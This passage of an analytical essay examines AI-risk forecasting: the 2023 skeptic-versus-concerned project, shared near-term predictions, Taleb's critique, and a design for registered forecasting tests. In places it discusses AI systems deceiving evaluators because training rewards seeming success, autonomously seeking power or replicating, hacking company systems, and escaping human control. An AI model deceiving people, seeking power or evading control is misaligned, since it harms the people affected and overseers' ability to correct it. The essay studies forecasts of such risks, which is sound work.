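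In the rest of their lists, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about progress on alignment and about misaligned behavior, while the skeptics wanted to see lethal technology or an AI system that had actually sought power. The METR question was the main exception, because it mattered to both groups. A theoretical argument had not persuaded the skeptics, but a demonstration would make the median skeptic ten times as worried.

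Events have clearly settled only one of the cruxes in the table, the mathematics question. It covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium problems, and an AI system would count as responsible for a solution if prompts to it had produced the key pieces. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 fits this description. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and that two organizations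 behind the proof-checking software endorsed the result the next day.

The skeptics had given this twice the probability the concerned group had, so the outcome favors their forecast by two to one. This single question is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics about catastrophe must also be skeptics about capabilities. The skeptics also gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group, 70% against 65%, that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030.

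In 2023, the median skeptic expected a result like the Riemann proof to leave their estimate almost unchanged, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried. Neither would have called the proof a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a possibility Williams raises in the article's subtitle.

The break-ins of 2026 are relevant to two other cruxes but settle neither. The question about disabling an AI system counted autonomous hacking as one way of seeking power. Anthropic had told its models to attack a target, so it is debatable whether they acted autonomously, and the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. The METR question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, and breaking into a company's systems shows at most part of one.

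The wording of the METR question was also ambiguous, so the camps could agree that the answer was yes and still disagree about what had happened. "Replication" might mean starting another copy on a rented server or taking over a well-defended data center. One skeptic noted that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that people would probably respond to the finding by strengthening safeguards.

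None of the cruxes in the table can count as missed before the 2030 deadline.

### What the camps agreed about

The two camps agreed more about the distant future than about this century. They also gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, with a median of 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

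They also gave similar odds that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, lead to the loss of half the population, or bring the typical person's well-being below 4 out of 10. The table shows the median probability that at least one of these happens in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
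| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because they are medians of separate answers, which may be inconsistent.

Nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the closeness of the 30% and 40% forecasts is little evidence about the actual risk. It does show that the skeptics don't think AI is harmless. Several described their own estimates as worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk was a high risk. The disagreement is largely about timing and severity. The final medians differ by a factor of about 170 for existential catastrophe by 2100, but by a factor of less than five for the broader set of bad outcomes before 2100.

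The camps also forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned camp and 1% in the skeptical camp, so their dispute isn't just about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

The two groups differ more on what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said never. The skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for example because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Concerned participants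 replied that AI could speed up its own development and could act in the physical world through people and computer systems, without robots.

The camps also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned camp and 2% in the skeptical camp, and even the lowest concerned forecast was above the highest skeptical one. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten said it would make them more worried and eight said less worried, and each camp included people with both views. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

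### Objections to the project

The most obvious weakness is the sample, which had only 11 people on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants at random to see how far the rankings depended on luck. The rankings of the top few cruxes were fairly stable, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely due to chance. The medians therefore describe these participants and are not reliable estimates for the two camps.

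The 5% figure depends on many guesses about how participants would change their minds, and these guesses were also unstable. One question was about two AI disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When concerned participants spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's initial estimate. People may also misjudge how they will react. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention.

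The way participants were chosen limits what can be concluded from their failure to persuade each other. The institute chose skeptics who had still put the risk below 1% after a chance to debate it in the 2022 tournament. It chose concerned participants partly because they could present their case well. People selected for firm, opposing views will be hard to persuade, and others might have converged more.

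Open Philanthropy's role could also have biased the results. It funded the project and recommended many of the concerned participants, and a panel of its researchers would have judged whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The organizers tried to balance the panel by drawing half its members from staff working on global health and half from those working on long-run risks. If the funder's interest in AI risk had biased the results toward alarm, we would expect the skeptics to have moved toward the concerned group, but they hardly moved. The funder may still have influenced which version of the case for concern the skeptics heard.

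One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake than superforecasters, because the researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter therefore took the skeptics' refusal to move as a strong sign that the argument for high risk was inadequate. But the institute had picked skeptics who already found the argument unconvincing, which weakens this inference. The commenter's reasoning also doesn't fit well with what happened, since the concerned group was the one that lowered its estimates, though partly because of outside events.

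Other commenters discussed why the concerned group relied more on theoretical arguments with many steps. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. The first commenter accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. Another asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything, since doing so only about AI would look like special pleading. Rosenberg and colleagues listed this as a subject for future research. Until someone tests it, the idea that the camps disagree because of deeper differences in how they reason is only a plausible reading of their conversations.

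*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later presented the project in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*. Peer review gives some assurance about the methods, but the sample is still small, and the questions that close in 2030 are still unresolved.

### The joint statement of 2025

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third author of *AI 2027* tried a less formal kind of collaboration with Kapoor and Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, had argued that AI's effects would be gradual, like those of earlier technologies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out the beliefs all five shared.

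Kapoor and the other authors agreed on much about the next few years. They expected AI to remain mostly a normal, tool-like technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does. They thought that existing benchmarks would probably be saturated by 2028, but that high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate real work. They also expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks, and to be unsuitable where errors are unacceptable, until at least 2029. They shared some policy priorities too.

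The two sides disagreed mainly about what comes next. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this a difference of paradigm. The *AI 2027* team expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do would no longer apply. Kapoor and Narayanan expected no such change, though that alone doesn't place them in the skeptical camp.

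In both the statement and the 2023 project, people who disagreed strongly about the long run expected some of the same near-term developments. The project includes probabilities and resolution criteria, so readers can calculate how much an answer should matter. The statement has named authors with public records, so readers can hold them to what they wrote.

But shared predictions can't show which side is right. If benchmarks are saturated by 2028 and AI still fails at routine tasks in 2029, both groups will have been correct. Evidence about self-improvement would be the most useful, and it may come sooner. The *AI 2027* forecasters now think that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027. If it does, Kapoor and Narayanan will have to explain why no break has followed, or concede that one has. If it doesn't, the forecasters will have to explain the delay.

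## Does near-term accuracy say anything about tail risk?

A tail risk is an unprecedented outcome that people judge improbable but extremely harmful. A good record on near-term questions supports someone's estimate of such a risk only if whatever made those forecasts accurate also helps in judging it. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates, but the data were too noisy to rule out a modest one.

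### Reasons to expect a connection

The same beliefs can shape both near-term forecasts and estimates of tail risk. Suppose a researcher thinks that training rewards AI systems for seeming to succeed, so more capable systems will deceive people more often. That researcher should predict more deception in next year's tests and a higher risk of catastrophe later. If deception becomes rarer as models improve, the researcher has a reason to lower both forecasts.

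Forecasting skill also seems to carry over fairly well between subjects. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information. The questions covered subjects as different as bond yields and the survival of the Syrian government. People who weigh evidence well across such varied subjects might also weigh it well on AI risk.

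Capability also affects risk directly, since an AI system has to be powerful to cause a catastrophe. Experts on the LEAP panel estimate that an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid until 2030 as if it is slow.

### Reasons to doubt it

Benchmark scores depend mostly on computing power, data and training methods. Whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on what AI systems try to do, who controls them and how governments respond. A forecaster can understand what drives benchmark scores very well and still know little about these other causes.

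The relationship between near-term outcomes and tail risk could also change. People can usually switch off today's AI systems. A system that could prevent this might behave differently, so even a forecaster with a long record of correct predictions about controllable systems might be wrong about it. Skeptics can likewise argue that frightening behavior by a poorly secured system in 2026 may be weak evidence about better-designed systems in 2060.

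Forecasting skill that worked in other fields has worked less well on AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI an anomaly because top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and it did so in September. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think these underestimates are a problem, since good forecasters are sometimes wrong.

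Forecasting skill also may not carry over from one form of question to another. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. Estimates of AI risk consist largely of conditional judgments, such as how likely AI is to escape human control if it becomes powerful. Humans may not have the same weakness, but a high score on ordinary questions does not guarantee skill at conditional ones.

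Forecasters improve through feedback, and rare events provide almost none. A weather forecaster who overestimates the chance of rain finds out within weeks. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance to events whose true chance is 1% has a 37% chance of seeing none of them happen in a hundred independent forecasts.

### Which steps toward catastrophe can near-term questions test?

An AI catastrophe requires roughly three things: someone builds powerful AI, the AI pursues harmful goals or serves people who do, and the defenses against it fail. The probability of catastrophe is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both.

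| Step | Near-term evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds powerful AI | Benchmarks, length of tasks completed, revenue | The camps already agree that this is likely by 2100 |
| It has harmful goals or users | Tests for deception, unauthorized actions, cases of misuse | Behavior may change as systems become more powerful |
| Defenses fail | Whether developers, victims and governments detect and contain incidents | Current defenses face much weaker systems |

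Most of the resolved forecasts concern the first step, the development of powerful AI. They can do the least to settle the dispute there because the camps nearly agree, with the skeptics giving it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Dividing each camp's final risk estimate from the 2023 project by these probabilities gives the implied chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists, about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. This calculation assumes that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, and it combines medians that may come from different people. If each camp thought the two remaining steps were equally likely, the skeptics would be giving each step about 4% and the concerned group about 48%.

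So even if powerful AI were certain to come, the two risk estimates would rise only to 0.13% and 23%, unless faster progress also changed the later steps. The camps disagree about how much it would change them.

Economists have a similar disagreement about AI and growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario and forecast how the economy would perform in it, so the researchers could separate disagreement about AI's progress from disagreement about its effects.

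Economists can disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose two economists both expect 2.5% annual growth without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%. Their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 3%. Now suppose two others also expect 2.5% without rapid progress and both give it a 30% chance, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other expects 9%. Their forecasts are about 2.7% and 4.5%. The second pair disagree far more, and no benchmark score would bring them closer, because they disagree only about how rapid progress would affect growth.

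The experts in the survey were more like the second pair. Most of their disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. In the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5%, and the range of plausible outcomes was much wider than in their overall forecasts. This shows that experts can disagree mainly about effects even in a field with centuries of data on earlier technologies. The same may not be true of disagreements about catastrophe, since slow adoption can hold back growth without making AI safe.

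### How much can we learn from quiet years?

Each year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence for the skeptics' view. If the concerned group's 20% risk by 2100 comes from a constant annual risk h over the 77 years from 2023, then (1 − h)⁷⁷ = 0.8, so h is about 0.29%. On the same assumption, the skeptics' 0.12% implies an annual risk of about 0.0016%.

The chance of going four years without a catastrophe is about 98.8% at the concerned group's rate and 99.99% at the skeptics' rate. That outcome is therefore 1.012 times as likely at the skeptics' rate. After four years without a catastrophe, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely to be right would put the probability that the skeptics' rate is right at 50.3%.

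Even this overstates what we have learned, because few people think the risk is constant. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament placed less than a hundredth of their extinction risk for this century before 2030, so they were almost as confident as the skeptics that the 2020s would pass without extinction. Years without a catastrophe count against forecasters only to the extent that they expected one in those years. If someone had given a 10% chance of catastrophe within four years, four years without one would favor the skeptics over that person by a factor of about 1.11.

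Smaller accidents might seem to offer a way around this problem, because they can happen repeatedly. Suppose one forecaster thinks that each release of a new AI system has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. If an accident happens, it favors the first forecaster by ten to one. If it doesn't, the release favors the second by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to one. Adding the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, gives the average evidence per release. If the true rate is 1%, that average is

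0.01 × ln(10) − 0.99 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.014

Reaching odds of 20 to one requires a total of ln(20), or about 3.0. That would take about 213 independent releases on average, or about 445 if the true rate is 0.1%.

The releases would also have to be independent, which is unlikely when companies use similar methods and copy each other's safeguards. Even a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes limits the effective sample size to 100, however many releases there are. This calculation also assumes a tenfold difference and accidents that people survive.

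### What an early warning can show

Near-term questions are much more informative when the camps expect different answers. In the 2023 project, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR or a similar evaluator would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI systems by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. Such a finding would favor the concerned group's forecast by 25 to one. No such finding by 2030 would favor the skeptics' forecast by 99 to 75, or 1.32 to one. At the constant rates above, about 96 quiet years would be needed to reach the same 1.32 to one.

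By contrast, the camps nearly agreed on whether AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. The skeptics gave this a 70% chance and the concerned group 65%, so a yes would favor the skeptics by only 1.08 to one. Dozens of such questions could resolve without showing which camp understands AI better.

However, a ratio of 25 to one in favor of the concerned group's forecast doesn't multiply the odds of catastrophe by 25. It shows that the group was better at predicting METR's finding, but the group could still be wrong about what would follow. Blake and Yael, the project's typical pair, disagree much more about the consequences than about the finding itself. Blake, the skeptic, gave the finding a 15% chance, and Yael gave it 31.5%. If METR makes the finding, Blake would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.22% and Yael at 30.5%.

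Suppose a reader thinks Blake and Yael are equally likely to be right, and that whoever is right about METR is right about everything else. The reader's initial estimate of the risk is the average of theirs, about 12%. If METR makes the finding, the odds become 31.5 to 15 in Yael's favor, and the reader's estimate rises to about 21%.

Suppose another reader thinks that being right about METR is no evidence of being right about the consequences. This reader starts at about 11%. After the finding, the reader still gives equal weight to 0.22% and 30.5%, so the estimate rises only to about 15%. The finding is itself evidence of danger, but it doesn't give this reader a reason to trust Yael more. The difference between 15% and 21% comes from assuming that whoever is right about the near term is more likely to be right about the consequences.

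Several warnings would be more informative than one if they had separate causes. Karger and colleagues recommend groups of early indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to each other. Benchmark scores meet neither criterion well, because they tend to rise together and mostly concern the step on which the camps agree.

### How quickly does accuracy decline?

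Few studies have followed forecasts for decades. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review published by Open Philanthropy, reports that it is hard to learn much from past exercises because many forecasts were vague and few included probabilities.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence. The researchers scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers (made in 1988 and 1997) and which borders would change (made in 1997). The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The simple rule assigns every country the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of change in the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

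| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The specialists in nuclear proliferation were still well ahead after 25 years, with half the average error of the simple rule. On borders, specialist knowledge never helped, and both groups' errors went from about 36% lower than the rule's after ten years to only about 12% lower after 25. Forecasting skill can therefore last for decades in some subjects but fade in others.

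Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The organizers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI changes quickly.

The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, the study's closest parallel to AI catastrophe.

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Others |
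|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two forecasts. But their 50- and 100-year forecasts were almost the same as everyone else's, so their better record can't help anyone choose between higher and lower estimates of the long-run risk.

The specialists' advantage on nuclear war is also weaker evidence of skill than their advantage on proliferation. When an event doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability gets the best score, even if that probability was too low. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Skeptics about AI catastrophe will likewise score better on that question for as long as no catastrophe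 happens.

The accuracy of technology forecasts also varies by time horizon and subject. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), one study found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Another study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 judged about 80% of those about computers and communications correct, compared with less than half in every other field. The second result is encouraging for long-range forecasts of AI capabilities, but those predictions were about what technology would do, not whether it would escape control.

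### Are forecasters calibrated at very low probabilities?

There is little direct evidence. The long-range study can't provide any, because its participants had to answer in multiples of 10%, and the organizers told them to round any chance below 5% down to zero. About 65% of their answers were zero.

Researchers can check small probabilities by adding them up and comparing the total with the number of events that occurred. If someone gives each of 200 groups a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, they should expect two attacks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* applies this check to a 2014 project in which biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the chance that various groups would use biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The upper ends of their estimates added up to 5.4 attacks, but apparently only one occurred. If attacks were independent and 5.4 was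 the right expected number, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 3%.

This suggests that the upper estimates were too high, and *The Returns to Science* lists it as one of several reasons to trust superforecasters' lower estimates of catastrophic risk over experts' higher ones. But upper estimates are supposed to be high, and one set of forecasts about bioweapons is weak evidence of whether AI experts exaggerate.

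Good calibration wouldn't be enough anyway, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues give the example of predicting the next pope. A forecaster who gives each of 100 candidates a 1% chance will be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them wins. Suppose a second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other candidates about 0.5% each. If a front-runner wins, the second forecaster will look badly calibrated, because one of the five candidates given 10% won, which is a rate of 20%. But the second forecaster knew more, having given the winner ten times the probability that the first did.

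*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) found that economists' average recession forecasts were reasonably well calibrated up to a year ahead, but that those made four quarters ahead had virtually no ability to distinguish quarters with a recession from quarters without one. The economists could still rely on how often recessions happen, but there is no such frequency for AI catastrophe, so a forecaster who can't tell dangerous conditions from safe ones has nothing else to rely on.

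### Taleb's objection to yes/no forecasts

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, argues that we can learn almost nothing about risk from good scores on yes/no questions. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. This is consistent, because the market might usually rise a little but occasionally collapse. Correct predictions about the market's direction would therefore be no guide to how much money the trader makes.

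The mathematical version concerns losses above some threshold K. Let P(x) be the chance that a loss exceeds x. The expected loss from events above the threshold is then

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term treats every event above the threshold as if it caused a loss of exactly K. The second adds the losses beyond K. If losses follow a bell curve, the second term becomes small relative to the first at high thresholds. But many kinds of disaster have fat tails, so extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve. If P(x) is proportional to x^(−α), with α greater than 1, the expected loss is α/(α − 1) times the first term. That is about seven times the first term when α = 1.16, the value Taleb associates with the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

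Suppose the annual chance of a major AI accident falls from 10% to 5%, while the average damage per accident rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. A forecaster who predicted fewer accidents would be right, but expected annual damage would have risen from $100 million to $500 million.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade" and argued that tournaments are the wrong way to assess extreme risks. They recommend studying the shape of the tail. When a risk can multiply through a whole system, as a pandemic does, they also recommend taking precautions without waiting for evidence of harm.

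Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that superforecasting was never meant to measure such risks. The tournaments' organizers chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes, so that skill would show. They argued that better forecasts of small events, such as naval clashes, could still provide early warning of large ones. They also argued that Taleb can't avoid probabilities, because he, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and dismissing those requires judging how likely they are. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, including the Large Hadron Collider.

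Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that skill at estimating the chance of crossing a threshold provides no information about the expected loss beyond it. They also asked for proof that refining the estimated chance of a conflict from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods' benefits to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested where this happens. Both sides of the exchange therefore agree that superforecasters' published record doesn't establish skill at estimating tail risk. This concession is the most important part of the exchange for the dispute about AI. It weakens the skeptical camp's claim to authority, because many of the skeptics in the 2022 and 2023 projects were superforecasters.

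Taleb's argument doesn't support the concerned camp's estimates, though. Statisticians can estimate the tail for wars and pandemics because there have been hundreds of them, but there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate α. His objection also applies less to extinction than to smaller disasters. A forecast of "more than a million deaths" doesn't distinguish one million deaths from one billion, while extinction has only one possible death toll. The probability of extinction is therefore the number the camps need, but it is hard to estimate.

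The choice of score makes that difficulty worse. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. This tenfold underestimate raises the expected Brier score by 0.009², or 0.000081. Saying 50% when the true chance is 51% raises it by 0.0001, so the Brier score can penalize a one-point error near 50% more than a tenfold underestimate of a disaster's probability. The logarithmic score penalizes the tenfold underestimate about 70 times as much as the one-point error. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest it for extreme risks for this reason, but it can't make up for the missing outcomes.

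### Do good technical forecasters understand politics?

Nardo argues that people who forecast AI capabilities well have little advantage on the questions that now matter most. These include how the public will respond to a serious AI incident, whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, whether job losses will cause a political backlash, and whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. Extending a trend line doesn't answer any of them. Most concern how well society would defend itself. So if Nardo is right, a strong record of forecasting AI capabilities, the first step toward catastrophe, is little evidence that someone can forecast the third step, the failure of society's defenses.

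The main evidence that forecasting skill doesn't carry over from technology to politics is the uneven record of Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026 and of *AI 2027*, which were both more accurate about technology than about politics. This is good evidence that politics is harder to forecast, but the best technical forecasters may still do better than others on political questions, even if everyone does worse on them. To find out, researchers would have to score many people on both kinds of question and see whether the same people do well. Nardo's examples come mostly from one forecaster, without a comparison group. The long-range study of world politics has a comparison group, and its border specialists had no advantage over other participants. But it tested whether knowledge of a subject helps within that subject, not whether technical skill helps in politics.

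Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* made less precise predictions than the 2021 story, even though a larger team worked on it for longer and looked only two years ahead. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. The forecasters may also have become better at recognizing what they didn't know, which would make their probabilities more trustworthy.

If technical skill doesn't carry over to forecasting tail risk, the concerned camp loses more credibility than the skeptical camp, because its best results are about capabilities. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, so they have a better claim to understand how governments will react. But those questions resolved quickly and concerned events with many precedents, and there would be no precedent for a government facing AI that it might not be able to control.

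## How would one design a registered test that both camps would accept?

Nobody has yet scored concerned and skeptical forecasters against each other on near-term questions that both camps helped to write. A registered test could do this. The organizers would publish the questions, the forecasts and the analysis plan before anyone could know the outcomes, so neither camp could later change what counted as success.

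### The protocol

1. Ask participants for their probability of existential catastrophe this century before they see any other question, and assign them to camps by the 10% and 1% thresholds. Recruit both specialists and generalist forecasters for each camp, so that a gap between the camps isn't really a gap between professions.
2. Let each camp write half the questions, and report the results for each half separately. Each camp will probably pick subjects on which it thinks the other is mistaken. If the skeptics' forecasts turn out too slow even on the skeptics' own questions, they can't blame the concerned camp's choice of questions.
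3. Divide each half equally among capability questions, harm questions and response questions, which ask what governments, companies and the public will do. With 60 questions a year, each camp would write ten of each kind.
4. State for every question which answer means faster progress and which means more danger. Name the data source, the deadline and the person who will judge the outcome, who should belong to neither camp and should not compete.
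5. Record the forecasts of simple baselines, such as no change and a continued trend, on the day the test opens.
6. Collect full distributions. For a numerical question, that means at least five percentiles from each participant. Everyone should answer in the same short period without seeing other people's answers.
7. Write down which results would count as bias, and commit to publishing the results whatever they are.
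8. Repeat the exercise each year with new questions.

The last step matters more than the number of questions. Suppose there are 20 capability questions a year, and a camp's errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a year and none between years. Each year's questions are equivalent to about three independent ones, so three years provide about nine. If the camp is well calibrated, the outcomes should fall on average at the 50th percentile of its forecasts. With nine independent questions, that average would fall below 31 or above 69 by chance only about 5% of the time, so the organizers could agree in advance to call such a result a bias.

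However, if a camp leaned so far toward slow progress that its true average was 70, a three-year test would detect the lean only slightly more than half the time, and a five-year test about three times in four. Both camps should agree beforehand that a short test with no significant result doesn't show that anyone is unbiased.

### Choosing questions with conditional trees

A test could follow every step above and still consist of questions that have little to do with catastrophe. To find more relevant questions, the Forecasting Research Institute developed the conditional tree, a chain of questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" that ends with the outcome people care about. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

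The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction, then thought of events by 2030 that would make them more worried. They picked one they considered at least 10% likely and said what their extinction estimate would be if it happened. Then they assumed it had happened and looked for another warning sign at a later date. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

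The interviews produced ideas that were too vague to use as questions, because "major progress" in some field can mean almost anything. A separate team turned them into 75 questions with precise criteria, and checked whether each could resolve yes without the event the interviewee had in mind, or no even if that event happened. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. McCaslin and colleagues kept 13, chosen partly by value of information (how much someone expects the answer to change their estimate), and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these.

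In one branch of the resulting tree, seven superforecasters start with an average estimate of 0.94% for extinction. The branch's first event is that by 2030 a panel of experts concludes that pathogens able to cause extinction are possible and will soon be practical to make at fairly low cost. The second is that by 2050 AI systems cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, and would raise their extinction estimate to 6.21% if they did.

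Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives 0.175%, so this branch contains almost a fifth of the total risk of 0.94%. The other branches contain the remaining 0.765% and have a combined probability of 97.18%, so their average estimate is 0.765%/0.9718, or about 0.79%. The superforecasters would become much more worried if both events happened, but only slightly less worried if at least one didn't. If neither happened, they would cut their estimate by about half.

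Only the first event can resolve soon enough for a near-term test. It is a good candidate because the superforecasters were unsure about it, giving it a 39% chance, and said on average that a yes would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk. They gave a similar chance, 35%, to AI systems independently buying more than $1 million of goods or services a year by 2030, but the answer to that question would hardly change their estimate.

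McCaslin and colleagues compared their 13 questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. But these ratings came from the eight superforecasters, and a question that matters to skeptics may not matter to the concerned camp. At the first stage, McCaslin's team had asked colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to guess those experts' ratings, and the guesses were poor. The question about AI purchases came from the bottom half of the list, yet the experts later gave it the second-highest rating of any question resolving by 2030. Each camp therefore has to rate the questions itself.

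With so few raters, one person can also determine the ranking. The top question for 2030 in both groups was whether AI systems would be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or accessing their money. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's rating was 25% of the theoretical maximum. The average for all eight raters was 3.55%, but it would have been about 0.5% without that person.

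People also break the same problem into different parts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's structure and filling in your own probabilities. In a registered test, each camp could build a tree of events and then assign its own probabilities to the other camp's tree. This would show whether the camps disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

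### How a 23% share became a 23% chance

Even an important question can produce useless data if people misunderstand it. This happened in LEAP, the panel introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The organizers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. They asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

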